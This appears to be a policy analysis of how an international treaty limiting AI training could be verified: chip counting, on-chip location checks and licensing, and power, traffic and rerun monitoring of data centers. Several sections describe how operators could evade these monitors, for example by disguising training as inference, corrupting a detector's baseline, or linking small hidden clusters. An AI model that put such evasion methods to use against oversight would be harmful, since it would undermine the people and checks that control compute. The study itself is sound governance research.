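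Even these figures assume that thieves take chips one at a time, but they would probably take whole servers, which often hold eight chips each. If 1 percent of the servers were missing, inspectors who read the serial number of every chip in 38 servers, just over 300 chips, would have only a 32 percent chance of discovering it. They would do better to sample 300 different servers. To be confident of noticing the loss of just two servers out of 12,500, they would have to look for about 9,700 of them, so they might as well count them all.

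Consolidation makes such a full count feasible, because a team can count 12,500 servers in a week if they are all in one building. The team would then use random checks mainly to confirm that the servers are real and contain the chips listed in the register.

However, these checks only test the register, so inspectors also need an independent estimate of how many chips there are.

### How many chips exist?

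Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

These numbers are almost certainly H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. The quarterly figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Production* include about 3.0 million chips made for the Chinese market, with a combined capacity of 1.09 million H100-equivalents, close to the paper's 1.12 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also gives Epoch's world total as 20 million H100-equivalents. The two units are easy to confuse because the world totals are similar. Epoch's quarterly figures, which are incomplete for the end of 2025, add up to 20.7 million chips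 and 18.1 million H100-equivalents.

A single country's share of the world's AI chips depends heavily on whether it is measured by number or by capacity. 何 reports that in October 2026 Epoch put China's share at about 18 percent by number but only 10 percent by capacity. A treaty needs both figures because inspectors count chips, while the limits apply to capacity.

The 20.2 million figure describes the end of 2025 and is badly out of date. The world's stock tripled during that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so about 13.5 million H100-equivalents were new. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that quarterly additions have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that pace held through 2026, companies would add roughly 34 million this year, for a total of about 54 million. This extrapolation could easily be off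 by several million.

Tracing a chip to an owner is also much easier than finding it. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, so a few companies' accounts show who owns most of it. But Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch had located the facilities for only 15 percent of the stock. An earlier search of public data, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered an estimated 10 to 20 percent of supercomputer capacity. Governments could compel owners to say where their chips are, which neither project could do. Most of the big owners would have little reason to lie, because their buildings are visible from the road.

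The unknown owners are a more mixed group. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists small cloud companies, national AI projects, ordinary businesses and scientific laboratories, most of which are presumably not hiding anything. The data also have gaps. Epoch mostly records a sale when the chipmaker delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and puts its estimate of smuggled chips in a separate category. Its Nvidia figures begin in 2022, and it leaves out smaller chip designers.

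Smuggled chips could make up a good deal of China's computing power. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. That would be around 1.5 million H100-equivalents at about one kilowatt each, the ratio Koopmanschap and Barten use. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to between 1.8 million and 4.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented capacity abroad. Inspectors starting from a range that wide could not tell whether a Chinese declaration of two million was honest.

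Even a small error in the world total would matter. Suppose 1 percent of a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents escaped the register. Those 200,000 could do 2 × 10²⁰ useful FLOP per second, so for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the largest when Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, they would need:

(5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (2 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

With 16-bit numbers, the larger run would take about 58 days. The 200,000 missing chips could reach the draft's ban of 10²⁴ FLOP in 83 minutes. If the stock is now 54 million chips, a 1 percent gap is 540,000 chips, and the larger run would take about 11 days. These times assume that one party holds all the missing chips and has connected them well. A gap of 200,000 chips would be much less dangerous if 12,500 owners each had 16.

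### Looking for chips that nobody listed

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear weapons program, partly close to sites the IAEA was already inspecting, as the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) recounts. Accounting for declared material had failed to reveal it. The IAEA responded by looking at each country's nuclear activities as a whole, and in 1997 its members agreed on a model for wider reporting and access. IAEA inspectors now try to confirm that a state's declaration is complete as well as correct.

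For chips, completeness gets harder to verify as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, without deliberate concealment, outsiders can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 megawatts. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled equipment, which look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same type of air-cooled units as a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-meter container with no distinctive equipment outside. Electricity records are also less useful for finding a site that small, because its 100-kilowatt load is ordinary for a mid-size business.

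The 10,000 limit rests on thin evidence from one open-source project, whose program searched satellite images and found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may detect considerably more. But a state could also hide a site better than the owners in such a sample, who took no care to hide theirs, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. The limit will also shift as chips improve, because satellites detect heat and buildings, not computing capacity. By Epoch's figures for speed and power, a site filled with Nvidia's B200s could hold nearly 15,000 H100-equivalents on the power that 10,000 H100s need.

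This is a serious problem for a 16-chip rule, because the smallest site that satellites can reliably find holds 625 times that many chips. Twenty undeclared chips would be very hard to spot from outside, so enforcement against small holders would depend on sales records, informants and the owners' honesty.

How much that matters depends again on where the ban starts. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 19 months for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Satellites and a reasonably good register might therefore be enough to enforce a ban at that level, unless a state linked many such sites. The MIRI draft's ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, so inspectors would have to find much smaller sites, which they currently have no reliable way to do.

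The most promising remedy is to track new chips before an agreement exists. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if no new chip can leave the factory unrecorded, inspectors only have to search for old ones. Given the growth figures above, a factory register that had opened in January 2026 would cover nearly two-thirds of the world's capacity by the end of the year. The register would miss chips made before it opened, but they would be a shrinking share of the total, and anyone trying to add to them would have to evade the factory count.

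## Why not leave chips where they are and control them remotely?

The main alternative to consolidation is to leave chips with their owners and control them through features built into the chips or attached to them. The university with 40 H100s could keep them in its basement, but the chips would report their location, record what they ran, or stop working when a license expired. Governments would not have to move the chips, and a small inspection body could monitor thousands of sites remotely. Some of these controls are already in use, while others exist only as designs.

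*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 ways of governing AI hardware into four groups: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. Physical inspection is currently deployable. Most of the on-chip controls that a treaty would need still require research and development, meaning they look technically plausible but have no working prototype.

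### Timing a chip's reply

The most advanced on-chip control is a location check. A reference server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key, which shows which chip is answering, and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

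If a server in Singapore messages a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia and gets a reply 4 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 600 km away. It can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

A fast reply lets officials "rule out that the chip is further away", as Erich Grunewald put it in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A slow reply is much less informative, since it could come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested network. The check doesn't reveal the chip's exact address or the data it is processing. It is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). GPS signals are also too weak to get through a data center's walls.

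The location check works only when a chip is switched on and connected, so Avellar and Grunewald point out that it would miss a theft during shipping or storage. The result is also only as reliable as the reference servers, the network and the chip's secret key. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security problem, since anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location.

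Location checks can work on many chips already sold, because recent chips contain the necessary key and need only an update to their firmware, the basic software that runs the chip. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on H100s. Nvidia's own version would reportedly start with Blackwell, the generation after the H100.

IAPS estimates that setup and several years of maintenance would cost less than $1 million. Avellar and Grunewald, citing the same paper, give up to $1 million for the firmware plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Even at $12.5 million a year, the servers would cost only about 23 cents per H100-equivalent if the world has 54 million of them. However, somebody would also have to keep a list of where each chip belongs and investigate any that don't respond.

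*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more cautious. It describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". It compares location methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are, and favors timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up leads. Timed replies scale better as the number of chips grows, but CSET warns that they have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. CSET expects them to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, which is a more modest goal than verifying a treaty.

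CSET also recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after several resales. A certified third party would run the servers that report chip locations, to avoid conflicts of interest. This independence would matter even more under a treaty, because China is unlikely to accept reports from an American chipmaker's servers, and the United States is unlikely to accept them from Huawei's.

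### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips' performance across data centers and could also indicate what country the chips are in. The company would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that the tool became generally available in May 2026, at no charge.

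Nvidia has since made the tool compulsory for some customers. In November, cloud providers in Southeast Asia reportedly had to join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On November 30, Nvidia announced a wider compliance program that requires emerging cloud companies outside the United States to install the software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the program covers more than 100,000 chips and uses server data and signal delay to check whether they are where they should be. Nvidia will also inspect sites in person, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. This is close to the combination that CSET favors.

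Ansari rated software location checks as near-term in April 2026, but they now seem to belong in the top group, at least where the customer cooperates. However, 100,000 chips is only about 0.5 percent of the 20.7 million that Epoch AI counted up to the end of 2025, and Nvidia's software cannot locate other companies' chips. Nvidia can insist on the software because these customers want to keep buying from it. A state that had decided to cheat, or that made its own chips, would have less reason to comply.

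The Chip Security Act would give such checks a legal basis in the United States. The version Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 also required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026, but it was still not law in early December. The committee's text, which Rehman quotes, gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. An early critic objected in Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that a tracking mandate does not fit how companies build, deploy and move chips. Nvidia's new requirement weakens that objection, although it barely addresses chips that have passed through several resellers.

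The Chip Security Act deals with chips' location and would not give anyone a way to switch them off. A supporters' campaign page, *The Chip Security Act*, says the Act forbids kill switches, but the wording it quotes only bars reading the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's operation. A chipmaker could still add one voluntarily, though Nvidia has publicly promised "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

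### Licenses that expire

Unlike a location check, a license could stop a chip. The chip would run at full speed only while it held a valid license signed by an authority. Each license would cover a set amount of time or number of operations, which the chip would count down as it worked. At zero, the chip would slow down or stop until its owner obtained another license. Researchers call the scheme offline licensing because the owner could load the license without connecting the chip to the internet.

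Ansari describes a RAND design in which a chip without a license runs at 1 percent of its normal speed. Intel already does something similar commercially, selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock. Another design, by James Petrie, spreads the license check over thousands of small circuits, each of which would disable an essential part of the chip without a license. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 percent. Ansari suspects that each circuit would need more than 40,000 transistors once engineers add protection against tampering.

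Licensing is best understood as a way to force regular checks, because an owner who wants more computing has to come back and ask for it. How often depends on the size of the cluster. To prevent 100,000 H100s from finishing a run of 10²⁴ FLOP between renewals, the authority could grant each chip no more than:

10²⁴ ÷ 100,000 = 10¹⁹ FLOP, or less than three hours of work

At each license renewal, someone would have to check that the chips had not been working on one long forbidden run. A large data center would need about nine checks a day, so it would be simpler to keep inspectors there. The university's 40 H100s would take 289 days to do as much computation as the data center does between checks, so a check every nine months would be enough. Licensing therefore suits small clusters much better than large ones, provided that the small clusters are not secretly working together.

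A license alone wouldn't show what a chip had computed, and the off-switches in Petrie's design would have to be built into the silicon, so they would work only in new chips. For existing chips, engineers might be able to build a cheap licensing system from the counters that already track the H100's operations. Ansari considers this the weakest option against an adversary, because Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, not security. Licensing that could resist a state still needs research and development.

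### Signed records of what a chip ran

With signed records, an owner could prove what a chip had been doing. At intervals during training, the chip would save a fingerprint of the model's weights (a short code that changes if any weight changes), record which data it was using, and sign both with its key. Inspectors would then choose one stretch of the training, repeat it on a computer that both sides trusted, and check whether the result matched. They could take the records from a random sample of chips, as Yonadav Shavit has proposed.

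Such a signed record can show that a declared training run took place as described. But to show that no forbidden run took place, inspectors would need records that accounted for every chip and every hour, and therefore a complete register of chips.

Some of the hardware needed for remote control already exists. An H100 can run a job inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's owner cannot look into, and can produce a signed statement about its own software. Ansari writes that these features don't yet work for jobs spread over several chips, and a large training run may use thousands. This claim may be out of date, because it relies on an earlier design paper, which noted that Nvidia had suggested adding multi-chip support in its next generation.

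A bigger difficulty is that Nvidia built these features to protect cloud customers from one another, not to protect a chip from a government that has it in a laboratory. A software update might let recent chips sign simple records, which would be enough if the owner cooperates. Baker and colleagues warn that anything stronger may require replacing insecure chips. Ansari classes training records reliable enough for a treaty as needing research and development, partly because no protocol for checking them is yet both efficient and provably secure.

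### A second processor that enforces the rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), the most ambitious proposal, would place a second, secured processor between the AI chip and the rest of the data center, so that all data entering or leaving the chip passed through it. The secured processor could count operations, compare the chip's memory with the job the owner had declared, and limit which other chips it could exchange data with. Several governments might have to approve a license before the chip could run. If the casing detected tampering, the device would erase its secret keys and could disable the chip permanently.

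In principle, a FlexHEG could verify more than the other controls, including how much computing a training run used and whether the chip did anything else. Its designers recommend open-source components so that anyone can examine the checking logic. They are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure, and strong physical protection could take several years. It is also unclear how much the second processor would slow the chip down.

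In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version of FlexHEGs could be designed and tested in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. Those two years have now passed. In April 2026, Ansari still listed FlexHEGs among the designs without working prototypes. The estimate may still be right, since it was about how long the work would take if somebody did it, but a treaty signed this winter could not rely on FlexHEGs.

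Fitting remote-control devices to old chips would also be a large job. Baker and colleagues think some versions could be added to insecure chips, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware around the chip. A technician would have to open each server, and someone the other side trusts would have to confirm that the device was genuine and correctly installed. The treaty partners would therefore need to find and visit the dispersed chips at least once before they could control them remotely.

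### Is consolidation the only feasible option now?

Scher and colleagues agree that consolidation might be unnecessary if chips could be monitored another way. But they argue that, because current chips have so little security, consolidation is the only feasible option for now short of destroying all existing stockpiles. They take their timetable from a 2024 report by Onni Aarne and colleagues, which estimated that good on-chip controls would take two to five years to develop. The estimate assumes that capable states might secretly try to break the controls but would face serious consequences if caught. Less secure versions might be ready within months.

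Development would be followed by a second delay. Aarne and colleagues expected new, secure chips to take about four years to spread. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about modifying old ones, which they think could take one to two years if governments are already tracking them. They knew of no significant progress when they published their draft in November 2025, so they applied the full two to five years from then:

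| Stage | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Secure controls developed | late 2027 | late 2030 |
| Old chips modified | late 2028 | late 2032 |
| New chips widespread | late 2031 | late 2034 |

A year later, the estimate still looks reasonable for controls that have to withstand a state. Ansari repeats a similar one, 18 months to four years of development and then four years of deployment, but it comes from the same report by Aarne and colleagues, so it isn't independent support. Ansari also found that on-chip metering, training records and hardware off-switches were all still at the research stage in April 2026, which is better evidence for the estimate. Unless serious work has begun since then, the dates in the table have slipped by about a year.

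By contrast, Nvidia's customers are already using location checks. This fits the forecast that less secure controls would come sooner, although the product took more than a few months to reach customers.

Four years may be too pessimistic an estimate of how long new chips would take to spread, because the world's stock is growing so fast. Suppose the stock is 54 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, and annual additions grow 2.5-fold, from about 34 million in 2026 to 85 million in 2027. If every chip made from January 2027 had secure controls, which will not happen, those chips would provide 61 percent of the world's capacity by the end of that year. But the 54 million older H100-equivalents would remain, and just a thousandth of them, 54,000, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about five hours. A treaty with a limit that low would still need a way to deal with the old chips, however good the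 new ones were.

Even so, "only feasible option" is probably too strong. Inspectors can visit chips where they are, and Scher and Thiergart wrote that physical inspections could begin immediately. The MIRI draft itself would leave data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents in place, so the argument for relocation applies mainly to smaller clusters, and is weakest for the smallest. Since the university's chips would need 289 days to reach the ban's threshold, location checks and two surprise visits a year might control them well enough, at less cost than moving them.

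The main risk in leaving chips where they are is that small clusters could be combined for a large training run. If 2,500 universities had 40 H100s each, they would have 100,000 in total. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters using computers on several continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. It is unclear whether such methods can match the largest training runs, but the MIRI draft also bans much smaller ones. Leaving small clusters in place would be much safer if the ban started at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

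### Wider ownership, narrower control

Opponents of consolidation can fairly object that moving the chips would cost money and that owners would lose working time. Dispersed chips are also harder to seize.

An owner who needs a license every few weeks only partly controls the chip. If one authority issues all the licenses, it can shut down every chip without using force. Remote licensing could therefore concentrate power more than moving the chips into ten large data centers would, even if ownership stayed as wide as it is now. Location checks and signed records carry less of this risk because they can't disable a chip.

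Ansari regards remote disabling as more a political problem than a technical one. It would give leverage to the few states that produce advanced chips, above all the United States, and importing countries would resist. The IAEA, by comparison, cannot remotely shut down a member's reactor. Petrie and the other designers of FlexHEG acknowledge that fully automatic enforcement is unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see it as violating their sovereignty.

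One remedy would be for several governments to sign each license, as Baker and colleagues suggest. Ansari rates joint control over training runs as speculative because it has no prototype and nobody has settled who would sign or what would happen if one signatory failed to answer.

Controlling chips remotely would also require much of the inspection system it is meant to replace. If a chip stops responding, it may have failed, lost its connection or been moved to another country, and someone has to visit its last known address to find out. Ansari argues that on-chip controls don't have to be unbreakable, as long as an attack costs more than it gains or leaves evidence. Even a state with excellent laboratories would struggle to alter thousands of chips one at a time, though a flaw introduced at the factory could affect a whole production run. But evidence of tampering is useful only if inspectors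 examine the chips, which requires knowing where they are.

A mixture of consolidation and remote control seems more practical than either alone. Inspectors would stay at the large data centers, where licenses would need renewing every few hours anyway. Owners could keep small clusters, subject to location checks and surprise visits, unless they failed to cooperate. Chipmakers would build stronger controls into new chips. Until those controls were ready, the system would be weaker than the MIRI draft's, and its main weakness would be small clusters working together.

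| | Consolidation | Remote control | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness | Inspections could start now, but moving small clusters would take months or longer | Location checks are in use, while controls that could withstand a state are probably years away | Could start now with weaker checks on small clusters |
| Cost | High for small owners and for facilities that need more space | Low for location checks, unknown for the rest | Less relocation, but it needs both inspectors and reference servers |
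| Privacy | Owners' hardware and data sit in a building that others run and inspect | Location checks reveal little, while signed records could reveal much more | Small owners keep their data on site but have to admit visitors |
| Coverage of old chips | Any chip that inspectors can find | Many recent chips through updates, others only with attached devices or not at all | Any chip that inspectors can find, with updates where possible |
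| Who gains power | Host governments and the companies that run the facilities | Whoever issues the licenses, probably the chip-producing states at first | Host governments and operators at first, then license issuers if new chips need licenses |

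## What would inspectors see of customers' computation?

Inspectors would still have to find out what the chips in a declared facility are doing. Article VII of the MIRI draft would require governments to accept continuous on-site checks of chip use, and the Coalition Technical Body would choose the methods. Scher and colleagues suggest inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, controls on the chips, declarations by the operator, and reruns of declared jobs. The list is open-ended, so customers could not tell from the treaty how much of their work foreign inspectors would see.

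Consider two customers of the same facility. A hospital sends a patient's notes to an AI model and asks about drug interactions. A drug company trains a model of 5 × 10²² FLOP on 64 H100s, which takes about nine days. The hospital is running an existing model, which the draft allows. The company's run is above 10²² FLOP, so it needs approval and monitoring. The methods below run from the least revealing to the most:

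| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open | What the customers give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | The declared chips are present | Everything the chips compute | Almost nothing |
| Measuring power and heat | When chips are busy, and often whether they are training | Which model and whose data | The timing of their jobs |
| Recording traffic volume | How much data moves between chips and across the boundary | What the data say | The size and timing of their messages |
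| Holding fingerprints of traffic | Whether the operator's records match what crossed the boundary | Work whose results stay inside | Control over how long the operator keeps their data |
| Rerunning sampled jobs | Whether the declared inputs give the declared results | Jobs that nobody declared | A copy of their data, held in a second facility |
| Reading code, data or weights | Whether a declared job breaks the rules | Undeclared or well-disguised jobs | Patient notes or trade secrets |

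Inspectors would need several of these methods because, as Baker and colleagues explain, declared and undeclared use call for different checks. For a declared job, a rerun can confirm that the operator described it correctly, and reading the code or testing the model can show whether the rules allow it. These checks don't help with undeclared jobs, so inspectors would have to look for those with power meters and traffic records. An operator trying to cheat would look for the weakest check, so even a very good rerunning system is of little use if nobody monitors the power meters.

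### Power and heat

A chip's power use varies with the computation it runs. Training repeatedly updates the model's weights, and each update shows up as a brief dip in power use that does not occur during inference.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Ansari had written a few months earlier that power use alone could not distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling. The experiment weakens that claim for a fast probe on a single chip, but not for a meter on a whole building.

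Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. The hardest disguise to detect mixed small updates into ordinary inference. Software that had not been trained on examples of this disguise caught it between 48 and 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power raised the detection rate to at least 98 percent.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded what permitted work looks like and flagged anything else, so the software needed no examples of forbidden work. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary queries, usually within about three seconds. An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, which is good for privacy because inspectors don't learn what the job was. But if the drug company ran a chemistry simulation it had forgotten to declare,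 the alarm would sound almost continuously.

False alarms could be a serious problem at scale. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, inspectors of a hall with 100,000 chips, each with its own probe, would receive more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but even one per chip per year would mean about 11 an hour across the hall.

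The operator could also corrupt the recording of permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting the best-hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to control the recording and regularly run training themselves to test the monitor. Kimpson used one chip and one small model, and did not adapt his disguises to the detector.

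A single meter for the whole building would be much simpler. In a large training run, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls with them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter that takes at least two readings a second. Five minutes of readings detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, or about three false alarms a day. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but a full day of readings still revealed at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way. In small-scale tests, training with that disguise also took from about two to more than three times as much computing to reach the same result.

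These figures come from simulated data in which the training run used 90 percent of the facility's computing power. A forbidden run on 1,000 chips in a 100,000-chip hall would use about 1 percent, and the hall's meter might well miss it. Missing it would be a serious failure under the MIRI draft, because 1,000 H100s could break the training ban in 12 days. Meters on individual rows or racks would be more sensitive, but there would be many more of them to protect and more alarms to investigate.

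A fast power probe on every chip could also be used to spy on customers. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that recovered a model's design and weights from chips' physical signals, and others that reconstructed users' text from traces of which parts of a model were active. Inspectors may be able to use much slower probes, because Gargiulo and Kulp's software lost little accuracy when they cut the number of readings by a factor of 256. That result doesn't show how much information a slower probe would still leak.

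### Traffic and wiring

Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer separate queries. Inspectors could therefore get some indication of whether chips are training a model by measuring the volume of traffic between them, without reading its contents.

Article VII would also let the Technical Body limit the speed of the chips, the speed of the links between them, or the number formats they use. With slow links, the hall could still answer the hospital's query but could not easily train a large model. This may be the best arrangement for the hospital, since inspectors could be fairly sure that the chips are not training without looking at its data. The drug company would need a hall with faster links, and probably closer monitoring.

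Slow links may not stay effective. Scher and colleagues base the suggestion on 2025 training methods, and some start-ups already train models over ordinary internet connections. As methods improve, the limits on link speed might have to tighten until they also slowed permitted work.

### A gateway that sends out only fingerprints

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a way to check content without showing it to inspectors. A gateway on every cable between the chips and the outside world would compute a hash of everything that passes, the same kind of fingerprint that chips could make of a model's weights. Identical data always give the same hash, but nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash.

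The hospital's query would arrive encrypted. A server at the entrance would decrypt it and send it through the gateway, which would overwrite technical fields that could carry hidden signals and even out the timing. The gateway would send the inspectors only a hash of the query and pass the query itself to the chips. The answer would leave by the same route, and the gateway would hash it too. The operator would keep the query and the answer.

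Weeks later, inspectors might pick that hash at random. The operator would have to find the query and answer behind it and send them to a secured cluster, which would rerun the model and check whether the result gave the same hash. The inspectors would learn whether it matched, but would not see the patient's notes.

Neither side would have to trust the other's electronics. Optical splitters, which only divide the light in a fiber, would give each side its own copy of the signals. The operator could confirm that nothing except hashes reached the inspectors, and the inspectors could confirm that nobody had altered the hashes.

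Inspectors would need to challenge only a random sample of records. By the same sampling formula as for chip counts, 3,200 challenges would have about a 96 percent chance of exposing an operator that had misreported 0.1 percent of its records.

Whether 0.1 percent is strict enough depends on the treaty. In a year, 100,000 H100s could do about 3.2 × 10²⁷ useful FLOP, and 0.1 percent of that is about three times the MIRI draft's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. To have the same chance of noticing 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would need about 10,000 challenges a year, or 28 a day, if every record represented the same amount of computing, which seems manageable for automated checks.

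Hashes protect long messages better than short ones. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a hash covered only one token, as it might if the hospital's answer were a plain "yes", an inspector could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or covering many messages with one hash. Including unpredictable details, such as exact times, would also make guessing harder.

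Inspectors would see very little of the underlying data, but the operator would have to keep it for as long as the agreement required. For 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues put the upper limit at 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard drives to store that much would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. Privacy may be a bigger problem than the expense, because the operator would hold more data than it otherwise needs to. A hospital could not have its queries deleted immediately, and a year of stored queries would attract thieves.

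The gateway would be less useful for checking the drug company's training run. Inspectors would hold hashes of the data that entered the facility and of the finished model if it left, but the nine days of training in between would produce hardly any traffic at the boundary. Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway mainly for inference and suggest further taps inside the facility as an additional safeguard.

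They also leave several problems out of scope:

- which jobs an agreement should allow, and whether a declared job complies
- finding data centers that nobody has declared
- guarding the buildings against hidden transmitters
- the method for rerunning a job exactly
- limits on unverifiable details in outgoing messages, such as chip temperatures

The gateway is supposed to stop the results of a forbidden job from leaving unnoticed. It would not prevent the job from running, and some information could still leak out inside ordinary-looking AI answers. The design is still conceptual. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

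### Repeating part of a job

Inspectors could check the drug company's run by repeating part of it, as they would with signed records from chips. Repeating 1 percent would take 64 H100s a little over two hours. The inspectors would need the code, the data used in that part, and the model's weights before and after it. These may be the most valuable things the company owns.

Baker and colleagues would therefore do the rerun in a small cluster with divided control. The inspectors would supply and run the computers. The operator would control the space around them, block wireless signals, check people on their way out, and let only a small amount of information leave, such as "pass" or "fail". *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a similar neutral data center that the treaty partners would build and secure together, so that neither could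 see the other's data.

Reruns do not always match the original results exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them slightly differently. Inspectors may therefore have to accept small differences, which a cheating operator could exploit. An operator might also submit fabricated results designed to pass a partial rerun. Researchers have proposed tests for such fakes, but Baker and colleagues still consider the problem unsolved.

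Much of the engineering needed for this monitoring is unfinished. Nobody can yet reliably predict how fast a declared job should run on a given cluster or how much power it should use, so it is hard to tell whether some of the computing went to undeclared work. Engineers would also have to develop suitable sensors, tamper-proof server enclosures, and secured clusters. They would need to redesign some of the fastest network hardware to record all the traffic between chips, and that hardware is often proprietary or built into the same package as the chip. Providing a sensor for every chip would require making and installing millions of devices.

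Baker and colleagues aim to catch violations that use thousands of chips for several months, and they accept that smaller violations could go undetected within the measurement error. That margin of error would be too wide to enforce the MIRI draft, because 1 percent of the chips in a 100,000-chip hall is enough for a run the draft forbids.

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about the schedule. They think engineers might build and install devices outside the chips after several months of focused work, and that inspectors could verify compliance with rules on data centers within a few years. They also acknowledge many unanswered questions about the cost and difficulty of recording network traffic at scale. Experiments in 2026 made progress on the sensors, but so far they cover only single chips and simulated buildings.

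### Reading code, data and prompts

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes the most intrusive methods. It lists 28 ways to enforce a ban on certain AI research. One is to run classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, on every prompt and answer to look for forbidden research. Others would review the code and data of training runs. An automated reviewer could report only violations and keep everything else from human inspectors. Scher, who is also first author on the MIRI draft, warns that without adequate safeguards, governments could misuse such tools for political repression or surveillance, or let secrets leak.

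Under the MIRI draft, the Technical Body's staff could look at the drug company's training data, because the company's training run is large enough to need monitoring. The draft calls for access logs and other controls to prevent staff from disclosing health records, trade secrets, bank data or classified material. Such controls make a leak easier to trace, but an inspector could still remember a promising molecule.

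For the hospital, however, a classifier would have to process the patient's notes just to establish that they had nothing to do with AI research. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous research, and they are unsure how hard the second would be.

How much inspectors have to read therefore depends mainly on what the treaty forbids. If it limits only the size of training runs, meters, slow links and reruns might eventually be enough, and no inspector would need to see a hospital's query. If it also forbids research topics, a person or a program has to read what customers write. Privacy is therefore a strong reason to keep the rules narrow, although Scher would reply that a limit on training size alone would fail as research made training more efficient.

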